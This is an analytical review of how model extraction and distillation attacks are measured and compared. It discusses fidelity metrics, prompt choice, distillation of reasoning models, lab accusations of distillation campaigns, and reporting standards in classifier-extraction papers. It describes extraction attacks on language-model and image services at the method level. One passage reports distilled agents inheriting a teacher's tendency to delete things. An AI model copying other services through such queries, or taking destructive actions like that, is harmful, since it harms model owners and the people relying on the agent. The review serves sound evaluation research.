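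BLEU, developed for machine translation, measures the shares of the copy's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the victim's answer. For copy B these shares are 12/13, 10/12, 8/11 and 6/10. BLEU multiplies them and takes the fourth root, which gives 0.76. It lowers the score if the copy's answer is shorter than the victim's. Copy A shares no two-word sequence with the victim, so it scores zero, or slightly above zero in versions that smooth out zeros. ROUGE, which comes from research on summaries, has several variants. The simplest, ROUGE-1, counts shared words. Its balanced form is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both answers, which gives 8/21 for copy A and 24/26 for copy B.

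Embedding measures use a neural network to turn text into vectors, so that different words with similar meanings can still match. One approach represents each whole answer as a vector and computes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Another, BERTScore, pairs each token in one answer with the most similar token in the other and averages the similarities. Either could treat "remain" and "left" as similar, which would raise copy A's score, but "56" and "66" are also likely to be treated as similar, which would raise copy B's.

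*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026), a benchmark of extraction attacks on language models, measures capability and fidelity separately. Capability is average accuracy on six tasks, and fidelity is the average BERTScore over 3,000 pairs of responses. The benchmark also reports the share of four-token sequences in a response that repeat earlier ones, because a copy can fall into loops that the other two metrics don't detect.

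Human judges can tell whether a copy's answer is right, but only if they check it. Gudibande and colleagues showed crowd workers answers to 255 prompts from ChatGPT and from a copy, without saying which was which. The workers rated about 70% of the copy's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, and GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends. Yet in one example, about a reinforcement learning method, the copy's answer had the same confident tone and tidy list as ChatGPT's but was completely wrong. The judges also rated quality rather than similarity, so a high rating alone does not show that anything came from the victim.

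If both models' token probabilities are available, an evaluator can give them the same text and compute the KL divergence between their predictions for each next token. Suppose copy B matches the victim's probabilities at every word except the number. There, the victim gives "66" a probability of 0.99 and "56" 0.01, while the copy gives them 0.40 and 0.60. The KL at that word is 0.86 nats, but the average over the 13 words is only 0.07, even though the copy would get the sum wrong 60% of the time.

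Small differences also add up over a long answer. An average difference of 0.01 nats per token comes to 5 nats over 500 tokens, so the victim is typically about 150 times as likely as the copy to produce an answer that the victim wrote. The choice of test text also affects the result, because a copy tested on the victim's text never has to continue from its own mistakes.

*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) recommends comparing perplexity across models, because exact matching is impractical for generated text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. It is e raised to the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token. The evaluator can compute the copy's perplexity on the victim's answers without the victim's probabilities, which most services don't reveal for every token. As with cross-entropy, the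 victim's own randomness raises the result. If the victim chooses between two equally likely tokens at every step, even a perfect copy has a perplexity of 2.

### The prompts are the evaluation distribution

Prompts are the test inputs for a language model, as photographs or random pixels are for an image classifier. *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (Krishna, Tomar and colleagues, 2019) showed early on how much the prompts matter. The victims were versions of the language model BERT, adapted to classify sentences or answer questions. The attackers also started from the public BERT model, and queried each victim with either Wikipedia text or random sequences of words.

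One victim model answered questions from SQuAD, a data set in which each answer is a phrase from a given passage. On real questions, the victim had an F1 score of 90.6, where F1 measures the overlap between the words of two answers on a scale from 0 to 100. A copy made using random queries alone scored 79.1, and a copy made using Wikipedia passages and scrambled questions scored 86.1.

Krishna and colleagues also trained five victims on the same data with different random seeds and compared their answers with each other. These models can serve as controls. The table gives the agreement in F1.

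| Questions in the test | Between independently trained victims | Between victim and copy |
|---|---|---|
| Real SQuAD questions | 90.4 | 86.6 (copy from Wikipedia queries), 78.1 (copy from random queries) |
| Wikipedia passages, scrambled questions | 53.0 | 59.2 (copy from Wikipedia queries) |
| Random words | 41.2 | 50.5 (copy from random queries) |

As they conclude, the low agreement on nonsensical questions shows poor functional equivalence, but the controls, which were other models trained on the victim's own data, agreed with the victim even less. The copies' agreement with the victim was 6 points higher than the controls' on scrambled questions and 9 points higher on random ones. On real questions, it was lower than the controls'. The attack therefore copied some of the victim's arbitrary behaviour, which only the nonsensical questions reveal.

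Accuracy can also understate copying. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, making 50 times as many queries raised the copy's accuracy from 66.8% to 72.7% and its agreement with the victim from 72.5% to 84.7%. The share of the victim's mistakes that the copy repeated rose from 62% to 75%. This share can be calculated exactly from the two models' accuracies and their agreement because, with only two possible answers, two wrong answers always match.

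Gudibande and colleagues found that the queries used for copying matter as much as the prompts used for testing. They used a broad collection of tens of thousands of conversations on many subjects and a narrow collection of 6,000 short factual questions with answers. ChatGPT wrote the narrow collection, modelled on ten examples from the benchmark Natural Questions. The table gives scores on that benchmark.

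| Training data from ChatGPT | 7-billion-parameter model | 13-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Questions like the benchmark's | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Training on the narrow data closed 64% of the larger model's gap to ChatGPT, while training on the broad data made both models worse, even though crowd workers had rated such copies highly. Broad imitation did not improve on the base model in any benchmark tested, including programming and general knowledge. The researchers concluded that copying had transferred ChatGPT's style but little of its knowledge, and that starting from a stronger base model helped far more than collecting more answers.

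The format of the answers may explain part of the gap in the table. Natural Questions counts an answer as correct only if it matches a reference exactly. The narrow data consisted of answers a few words long, whereas the broad data trained the models to write at length. A copy that gave the right name within a paragraph would score zero. The paper describes the test in one place as including three example answers and in another as including none, and format would matter more without examples. Having a person check whether the correct answer appears anywhere in the response would help distinguish a loss of knowledge from a change in format.

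*ReAD* (2026) makes such side effects easier to find by training a student towards one capability at a time and then testing it on all of them, with training budgets such as 20, 80 and 150 million tokens. The results form a matrix in which each cell gives the change in one capability after training on another. For extraction, this would show whether an attack on a model's coding ability, for example, also copied its mathematical ability or made the student worse at mathematics.

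### Do closer copies perform better?

Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, tested whether students that imitate their teacher more closely also do better. They used Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, with students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and teachers of 3 to 14 billion. They applied three distillation methods and tested the students on 19 tasks: six in mathematics, eight in commonsense reasoning and five in following instructions.

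Distillation helped small students most. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the best method raised average math accuracy by 10.4 points for the smallest Qwen student and by 0.2 points for the largest.

Ramesh and colleagues measured the student's similarity to its teacher in two ways. Agreement compares only the final answers. Fidelity is the BLEU score between the two models' written reasoning or, on the instruction tasks, between their responses. Fidelity was only weakly linked to performance. The rank correlations, which can run from −1 to 1, were between −0.25 and 0.01 in mathematics and between −0.13 and 0.30 on the instruction tasks, and none was statistically significant. All six correlations between agreement and performance in mathematics were negative, the lowest being −0.63 on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems. They infer that effective students depart from their teachers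 instead of mimicking them.

The individual cases support a weaker claim, that fidelity and correctness do not always coincide. In one, a student followed the teacher's steps but computed 28 × 4 as 56, so its fidelity was high but its answer was wrong. In another, the student took entirely different steps and got the right answer.

However, the negative correlation on MultiArith cannot be between accuracy and agreement. The largest Qwen teacher was 96.2% accurate and its most accurate 7-billion-parameter student was 97.2% accurate, so the two must have agreed on at least 93% of the problems. A 0.5-billion-parameter student of the same teacher was 86.2% accurate, so it could have agreed with the teacher on at most 90%. The same limits apply to the other pairs, so accuracy and agreement must rise together.

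Elsewhere the paper uses "performance" to mean the improvement from distillation, which would explain the negative correlation if it means the same here. Small students improve most because they start furthest behind, but they still end up furthest from the teacher, so the correlation would reflect student size. If the fidelity correlations use the same quantity, they have the same flaw. Comparing only students of equal size would test the paradox in the title more fairly.

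BLEU also overstates how much reasoning the students copied. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the smallest Qwen student's fidelity to the largest teacher was 51.4 after distillation, only about 4 points higher than the 47.3 it scored after ordinary fine-tuning. Teacher and student had both learned from the same 10,000 worked solutions, so they set out calculations in a similar way.

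There is no ceiling to compare these scores with, such as the agreement between two answers from the teacher. The "self-agreement" that Ramesh and colleagues report compares the student before and after distillation. As a check on BLEU, they also computed embedding similarity, and the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.97. The reported p-value, about 10^−9, corresponds to only about 15 data points, so they presumably compared averages. A high correlation between averages doesn't show that the two measures agree on individual answers such as copy A's.

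### Copying models that reason

Newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning is now the valuable thing to copy. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert points out that classical distillation requires the teacher's probabilities, which are not available through a service's interface. Developers train on the teacher's text instead.

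According to Lambert's later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, developers use that text early, in data sets of about a million prompts, to start a model reasoning. Much of the final performance then comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on its own attempts. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) likewise describes a strong model's output as an efficient way to start a model reasoning, but far from the main cause of Chinese laboratories' progress. Both are informed judgements by practitioners rather than controlled measurements.

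If they are right, a benchmark score for the finished model is weak evidence of what it learned from its teacher. The comparison needs a control that starts from the same base model and goes through the same reinforcement learning, but without the teacher's text. The teacher's strength is also a poor guide to how much the student gains. Lambert reports that open projects have often found a smaller, surprising model to be the best teacher. Ramesh and colleagues saw a mild version of this effect, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter student averaged 74.9% in mathematics after learning from a 7-billion-parameter teacher and 73.8% after learning from a 14-billion-parameter one.

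Copies can also acquire behaviour that capability benchmarks don't test. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) studied agents, models that act through software tools. In one setting, 8-billion-parameter students learned from a teacher of the same size that tended to delete things. The students chose deletion 35.5% of the time, against a baseline of 1.2%. The rate varied from 8.8% to 59.8% between training runs, so a single run would have been a poor estimate of how much transferred.

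### What laboratories report about their own models

The research above measures the copies. Public accusations of large-scale distillation mostly report how much the accused companies asked and what they asked about.

Anthropic attributes over 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax. It says the prompts targeted abilities including reasoning, coding and tool use, and that the laboratories' advances depend in significant part on capabilities taken from American models. It gives no test results for the resulting models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that seemed intended to replicate Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English, also without testing a copy. OpenAI told US lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on its capabilities,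 according to a memo covered by the Taipei Times (2026).

The advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI makes the strongest claims. It puts the total at billions of tokens across millions of exchanges and calls distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy. Its executive summary says distillation saves time and money but does not give figures for the savings.

The amount of text collected from a model is a poor substitute for measuring how much it improved the copy. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude. His own team used 20 billion tokens to fine-tune its open model Olmo 3, and he accepts that the larger amount could meaningfully improve a model, but he expects DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have had a negligible effect. He also calls quantity "a pretty crude way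 to measure impact", because researchers have often seen a teacher model's outputs make a student model worse.

A list of the models that were queried also does not establish what a copy learned. The advisory names GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, months before GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 existed, so those two can only have contributed to later versions.

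The accounts also conflict over Moonshot's model Kimi K3. According to the advisory, Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had much influence. K3's benchmark scores can't settle this, because K3 could score well under either account. Retraining K3 without the Fable 5 data would settle it, but only Moonshot could do that.

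## Why can figures from different papers rarely be compared?

Academic papers test their copies, but rarely under the same conditions. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk and colleagues examined 47 papers on stealing image classifiers, the largest group of extraction attacks. They checked each paper for test accuracy, label agreement and transfer rate, and found that no measure was reported in all 47. Accuracy is the most common, and agreement is often missing.

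Attackers in two papers that report the same measure may have very different amounts of help. Oliynyk and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's data (from the victim's own distribution, from the same subject area, unrelated, or entirely synthetic), by what the victim returns (labels, probabilities, or explanations and gradients), and by whether the attacker's model has the same architecture as the victim's. This gives 24 scenarios, and they argue that only attacks in the same scenario can be compared fairly. No scenario contains more than 11 of the 47 papers, and a quarter of the scenarios contain none. Few papers define what their attacker knows, so Oliynyk and colleagues had to infer most of it from the experiments.

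Even these 24 scenarios do not account for pretraining, or starting from weights already trained on another data set. Only seven of the 47 papers report whether the victim was pretrained, and 18 report whether the surrogate was, so Oliynyk and colleagues could not sort the papers by it. Splitting the scenarios by whether the surrogate was pretrained would double their number to 48 and leave fewer comparable papers in each.

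### The same word for different quantities

Papers use different names for label agreement. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, call it fidelity and list five other names from the literature: extraction accuracy (Tramèr and colleagues' term), label prediction match, similarity, agreement and approximation accuracy. Readers can translate between these names, but it is harder to notice when two papers use the same name for different quantities.

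Hu and Pang (2021), in *Model Extraction and Defenses on Generative Adversarial Networks*, copied models that generate images. Such models return no labels, so they used the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far apart two collections of images are. They call the distance between the surrogate's images and the victim's "accuracy", and the distance between the surrogate's images and the victim's training images "fidelity". These meanings are roughly swapped from those used for classifiers, where accuracy compares the surrogate with the truth and fidelity compares it with the victim. Lower values are better here because both measures are distances.

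*Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) uses "fidelity" for the R² between the surrogate's outputs and the victim's. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the surrogate's mean squared error to the variance of the victim's outputs. An R² of 0.90 means the mean squared error is a tenth of that variance, not that the models agree on 90% of inputs. The attack used 500 queries, a budget the paper calls "inseparable from the reported fidelity".

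### What papers omit or do differently

Some papers report the surrogate's accuracy but not the victim's, which makes their results hard to compare with others. *Attackers Can Do Better* lists results from 34 earlier papers on attacks against CIFAR-10 classifiers, and seven of them give no accuracy for the victim. In one of the seven, the surrogate was 80.9% accurate after 30,000 queries. In another paper on the list, the surrogate was 79.0% accurate, 3.5 points below the victim's 82.5%. If the first victim was 95.5% accurate, as several on the list were, its surrogate fell 14.6 points short despite being more accurate than the second surrogate.

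Oliynyk and colleagues advise researchers to leave standard test sets unmodified. Test images are attractive as queries because they come from the victim's own distribution, but using them as queries leaves fewer for evaluation. If an attacker queries 9,000 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, only 1,000 remain, and the margin of error at 90% agreement grows from ±0.6 to ±1.9 points. Two papers that evaluate on different sets of 1,000 images could easily report figures two points apart for equally good copies.

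Figures from different papers are hard to compare when the victims differ. The next table shows results from *Attackers Can Do Better*, which used the same method against three CIFAR-10 classifiers. Each surrogate was a ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on the victim's labels for 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images. All figures are percentages.

| Victim | Victim's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy | Agreement |
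|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet, trained from scratch | 91.76 | 96.29 | 91.95 |
| ResNet-34, trained from scratch | 93.61 | 96.67 | 93.50 |
| ResNet-34, pretrained | 97.14 | 96.49 | 96.84 |

The surrogates learned the task about equally well from all three victims, but their agreement with the victims differed by almost five points because the weaker victims made more mistakes that the surrogates didn't repeat. Readers of a paper that reported only accuracy would therefore conclude that the choice of victim hardly matters.

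An attacker's images may include some of the victim's training images, even when the two sets are supposed to be separate. *Attackers Can Do Better* uses CINIC-10 as data from the same subject area, and CINIC-10 combines images from CIFAR-10 with downsized images from ImageNet. An attacker who draws from it without filtering would send a victim model trained on CIFAR-10 some of its own training images. Oliynyk and colleagues found that some researchers remove such overlaps, while others keep them and report their size.

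Researchers also disagree about what counts as the victim's own data. Suppose someone trains the victim on half of a data set and attacks it with the other half. Some papers would call the attacker's half "original" data because it has the same distribution. Others reserve that word for the exact images the victim trained on.

*Pretrained surrogates.* The table below gives the percentage of test inputs on which each surrogate gives the same label as the ResNet-34 victim trained from scratch. The attacker chose images at random and received only labels. The generated images came from Stable Diffusion.

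| Surrogate | Attacker's images | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 45,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet, from scratch | CIFAR-10 | 51.0 | 81.1 | 91.4 |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | CIFAR-10 | 82.5 | 91.0 | 93.4 |
| ResNet-34, pretrained | CIFAR-10 | 78.7 | 90.5 | 93.5 |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | CINIC-10 | 71.5 | 84.7 | 89.6 |
| SimpleNet, from scratch | Generated | 24.6 | 43.5 | 68.3 |
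| ResNet-18, pretrained | Generated | 66.3 | 73.4 | 77.3 |

With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, replacing SimpleNet with a pretrained ResNet-18 raises agreement by more than 31 points. Some of that gain may come from the change in architecture rather than from pretraining. If a paper reports neither the architecture nor the pretraining, its readers will attribute the gain to the attack.

*Query budgets and queries needed.* A query budget is the most queries an attacker may send, whereas the number of queries needed is the number after which more would bring little improvement. Oliynyk and colleagues found that papers use the terms interchangeably. In the second row of the table, agreement is 91.0% after 10,000 queries and 93.4% after 45,000. One paper could report that this attack needs 45,000 queries and another that it reaches 91% agreement with 10,000, and the attack would look four and a half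 times as efficient in the second paper.

Papers also differ in which queries they count. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend including any images that the attacker has the victim label for validation (choosing training settings). *Attackers Can Do Better*, an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, reports agreement on 5,000 validation images. Calculating this agreement requires the victim's labels, so the paper's 1,000-query attack would count as 6,000 queries under the later recommendation.

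Papers define "data-free" attacks differently. Some use the term only for attacks that use no real data at any stage. Others require only that the surrogate be trained on synthetic data, even if the generator that produced it was trained on real images. Oliynyk and colleagues used the looser definition in their review.

*Attackers Can Do Better* claims the first effective data-free attack that uses fewer queries than the victim has training images. Its best version reached 78.6% agreement with 10,000 queries, while most of the other data-free attacks it lists used at least a million. But the attack generates its images with Stable Diffusion, which was trained on a vast number of real pictures, and its surrogate started from ImageNet weights. With 10,000 generated images, the surrogate reached 73.4% with those weights and only 43.5% without them. The low query count therefore depends heavily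 on real data that the attacker obtained indirectly, through pretrained models.

### Experiments that change one factor at a time

*Attackers Can Do Better* ran 180 versions of the attack against each of its three victims, varying the surrogate, the data, the number of queries and how the queries were chosen. The table above shows that the importance of one factor can depend on the others. On CIFAR-10 images, the gap between the SimpleNet and ResNet-18 surrogates shrinks from 31 points with 1,000 queries to 2 points with 45,000. On generated images, the gap is still 9 points with 45,000 queries. For a ResNet-18, the gap between CIFAR-10 and generated images is 16 points with either number of queries. Applying a fixed correction for the surrogate therefore wouldn't make figures from two papers comparable.

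The method of choosing queries mattered less. Active learning, which picks the images that are most informative for the current surrogate, changed agreement by between −2.2 and +5.2 points on generated images. Part of that range may be noise. When the victim was the pretrained ResNet-34 and the attacker chose generated images at random, agreement fell from 72.1% to 69.2% as queries rose from 5,000 to 20,000. More data should not make a surrogate worse, so a gain of two or three points from one run is weak evidence for a new method.

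In *SecurityNet*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) instead kept the attack fixed and varied the victim. They collected 910 public image classifiers and attacked 389 of them in the same way. The attacker had half of the victim's training images, received the victim's probabilities for every class, and trained a ResNet-18 for 30 passes through the data. The second column below is the surrogates' average accuracy divided by the victims'. The third is the correlation between a victim's accuracy and its surrogate's.

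| Task | Share of the victims' accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN house numbers | 95% | −0.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | −0.69 |
| ImageNet | 50% | −0.84 |
| CIFAR-100 | – | −0.87 |

The recipe looks excellent on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, and poor on ImageNet, where the surrogates averaged 36.3% accuracy and the victims 73.1%. Replacing the attacker's training images with ImageNet pictures lowered the surrogates' accuracy by an average of 19% on CIFAR-10, 28% on SVHN and 42% on CIFAR-100. These must be relative falls, because the CIFAR-100 surrogates started at about 50% accuracy at most.

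The negative correlations mean that more accurate victims were harder to copy, whereas *Attackers Can Do Better* concludes that they are easier to copy. The choice of measure explains part of the conflict, because *Attackers Can Do Better* bases its conclusion on agreement, and its surrogates' accuracy barely changed with the victim. Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.991 between accuracy and agreement across their 389 attacks, but this doesn't rule out that explanation, because the figure pools easy tasks with hard ones. Two measures that are both high on SVHN and both low on ImageNet will correlate strongly even if they diverge among the victims for one task.

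Differences in training probably explain more. On CIFAR-10, the surrogates in *SecurityNet* were trained on 25,000 images with full probabilities and were about 76% accurate. The pretrained ResNet-18 in *Attackers Can Do Better* was trained on 20,000 images with labels alone and was 93% accurate, and even SimpleNet, trained from scratch, reached 85%. The *SecurityNet* surrogates therefore seem to have been much less accurate than their data allowed. Insufficient training would also explain why, surprisingly, replacing the ResNet-18 in *SecurityNet* with a much larger network reduced accuracy by an average of 6% on SVHN, 29% on CIFAR-10 and 47% on CIFAR-100. A large network usually needs more training, so the result may not hold for an attacker who trains for longer. Testing the pretrained surrogates from *Attackers Can Do Better* against the *SecurityNet* victims would show which conclusion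 holds.

The choice of victims can even reverse the sign of the correlation between victim quality and copy quality. Among poorly performing CIFAR-10 classifiers that security researchers published, the correlation was +0.998, so better victims gave better copies. Victims in research papers are often weaker than public models. On CIFAR-100, victims in several well-known papers averaged 69.0% accuracy, compared with 78.5% for the public models.

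### How 85% can beat 90%

Suppose two papers each introduce an attack on a ten-class image classifier. Paper A reports 90% agreement and paper B reports 85%. The details below are invented.

| | Paper A | Paper B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the victim | 90% | 85% |
| Victim's accuracy | 95% | 88% |
| Victim's answer to each query | All probabilities | Label only |
| Queries | 50,000 | 5,000 |
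| Surrogate's starting weights | Pretrained | Random |
| Agreement of a control trained without the victim | 89% | 70% |

Paper A's attacker has ten times as many queries as Paper B's, fuller answers and a pretrained model to start from. A model with no access to the victim would have agreed with the victim on 89% of the images. Paper A's attack therefore removed only 1 of the remaining 11 percentage points of disagreement, while Paper B's attack removed 15 of 30.

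That comparison favours B but doesn't prove that its attack is better, because a weak control leaves more room for improvement. A third team runs A's attack on B's victim, with 5,000 queries, labels only and random starting weights. It reaches 78%, compared with 85% for B's attack. The team then runs B's attack under A's conditions, where it reaches 92%, compared with 90% for A's. B's attack is better in both settings, although anyone who read only the two abstracts would have chosen A's.

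If each attack had performed better in one setting, neither would be better in general. A might suit an attacker who can make many queries, and B might suit one who can make only a few.

### What a comparable report contains

Several works propose ways to avoid such mistakes. The table combines their recommendations with the controls from earlier studies of distillation and extraction.

| What to report | Source |
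|---|---|
| The accuracy of both models and the agreement between them | Oliynyk and colleagues |
| Results on the complete, unmodified test set | Oliynyk and colleagues |
| The attacker's data and any overlap, the victim's form of output, both architectures, and all pretraining | Oliynyk and colleagues |
| Agreement at several numbers of queries | Oksuz and colleagues |
| What each query returns, and how much work it makes the victim do | Oksuz and colleagues |
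| The same attack without the extra information under study | Oksuz and colleagues |
| Agreement of a control model that never learned from this victim | Stanton and colleagues |
| Results on well-trained public victims | Zhang and colleagues |
| Separate scores for capability, similarity and output quality | *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* |

A curve of agreement against queries lets readers compare two attacks with the same number of queries or at the same level of agreement. Oksuz and colleagues recommend both comparisons, which can give different impressions of the same result. One study they review covers MEGEX, an attack that uses the victim's gradients. MEGEX reached 81.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 2.5 million queries, while an earlier attack needed 20 million to reach the same accuracy. With 20 million queries, MEGEX reached 91.61%. A paper could therefore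 report that MEGEX needs one-eighth of the queries or that it is about ten points more accurate.

A query count should also be reported with a description of what each response contained. Oksuz and colleagues cite an experiment in which a surrogate for MNIST digits reached 95% accuracy with 10 gradient queries or 1,000 label queries. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and a gradient gives a number for each, so the 10 gradient responses contained at least 7,840 numbers, compared with 1,000 labels. Some explanations also require the service to run its model many times per request, so its costs may rise even when the query count stays low.

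Another metric is the share of the victim's mistakes that the surrogate repeats, which *Attackers Can Do Better* reports. The pretrained ResNet-34 surrogate repeated 51% of the victim's mistakes when the ResNet-34 victim was also pretrained, but only 21% when the victim was trained from scratch. The paper suggests that a surrogate learns the victim's mistakes better when both models are pretrained or neither is.

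The counts behind these percentages make that explanation less convincing. The surrogate repeated 147 of the pretrained victim's 286 mistakes on the test set, and 135 of the other victim's 639. The number of repeated mistakes is nearly the same, and many of them may be on images that almost any network gets wrong. Testing a control model on the same images would show how many.

### What comparability costs

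Some of these items take almost no extra work to report. Researchers who own the victim can report agreement as well as accuracy by comparing labels they already have. They could also publish the victim's and surrogate's labels for each test input. For CIFAR-10, this is a file of 10,000 pairs, from which anyone could calculate accuracy, agreement, repeated mistakes and margins of error.

Curves and controls require training more models. Five query counts, with three training runs at each and one control for every surrogate, require 30 models instead of one. That is feasible for small image classifiers, since *Attackers Can Do Better* trained 540 surrogates. It may take too much compute for language models with billions of weights, where a single control at the largest query count would be a reasonable minimum.

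Attacks on commercial services can't meet the full standard. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that outsiders may be unable to measure accuracy on the victim's original task, and that the owner may change the model during the study. They still recommend testing attacks on these services, because such tests show whether an attack works under real restrictions. Researchers could get the missing figures by repeating the attack on a victim they control.

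### Can one standard suit every goal?

Attackers want different things, so any single test will favour some of them. Oliynyk and colleagues accept much of this objection. Giving real images to a data-free attack would make it comparable with others but defeat its purpose. An attacker may also want only some of the victim's classes. In one study they cite, surrogates that copied only some classes scored higher than full copies made with the same number of queries. Such a surrogate would fail a test on all the classes.

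The language-model benchmark *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* shows that attacks are hard to compare even under matched conditions. It ran six attacks with the same victim, the same initial surrogate and 1,000 queries each. Model Leeching averaged 61.05% accuracy, close to the best average of 61.12%, but its answers were the least similar to the victim's, with a BERTScore of 0.073. The most faithful attack, QEDKS, had a BERTScore of 0.349 but averaged 59.10% accuracy. A third attack, GAD, had the lowest average accuracy but the highest score on school mathematics. The ranking can also change with the number of queries, because raising it to 10,000 made some surrogates less faithful. The benchmark therefore gives no overall score.

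These results are a good argument against a single ranking of attacks, but not against common reporting rules. Such rules are useful because nobody can recover a figure that a paper left out, while a thief or someone preparing an evasion attack can ignore any they don't need. The benchmark also shows that researchers can use the same models and tests for every attack, even when each attack has its own queries and training method.

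A shared standard could keep researchers on the same few easy tasks. In 45 of the 47 papers that Oliynyk and colleagues examined, the attacks already target classifiers of CIFAR-10, MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. One attack that queries with random noise works on MNIST but fails on CIFAR-10, and the *SecurityNet* recipe lost far more accuracy on ImageNet than on images of house numbers. A new attack therefore needs at least two experiments, one that repeats an earlier paper's conditions exactly and one on a harder task.
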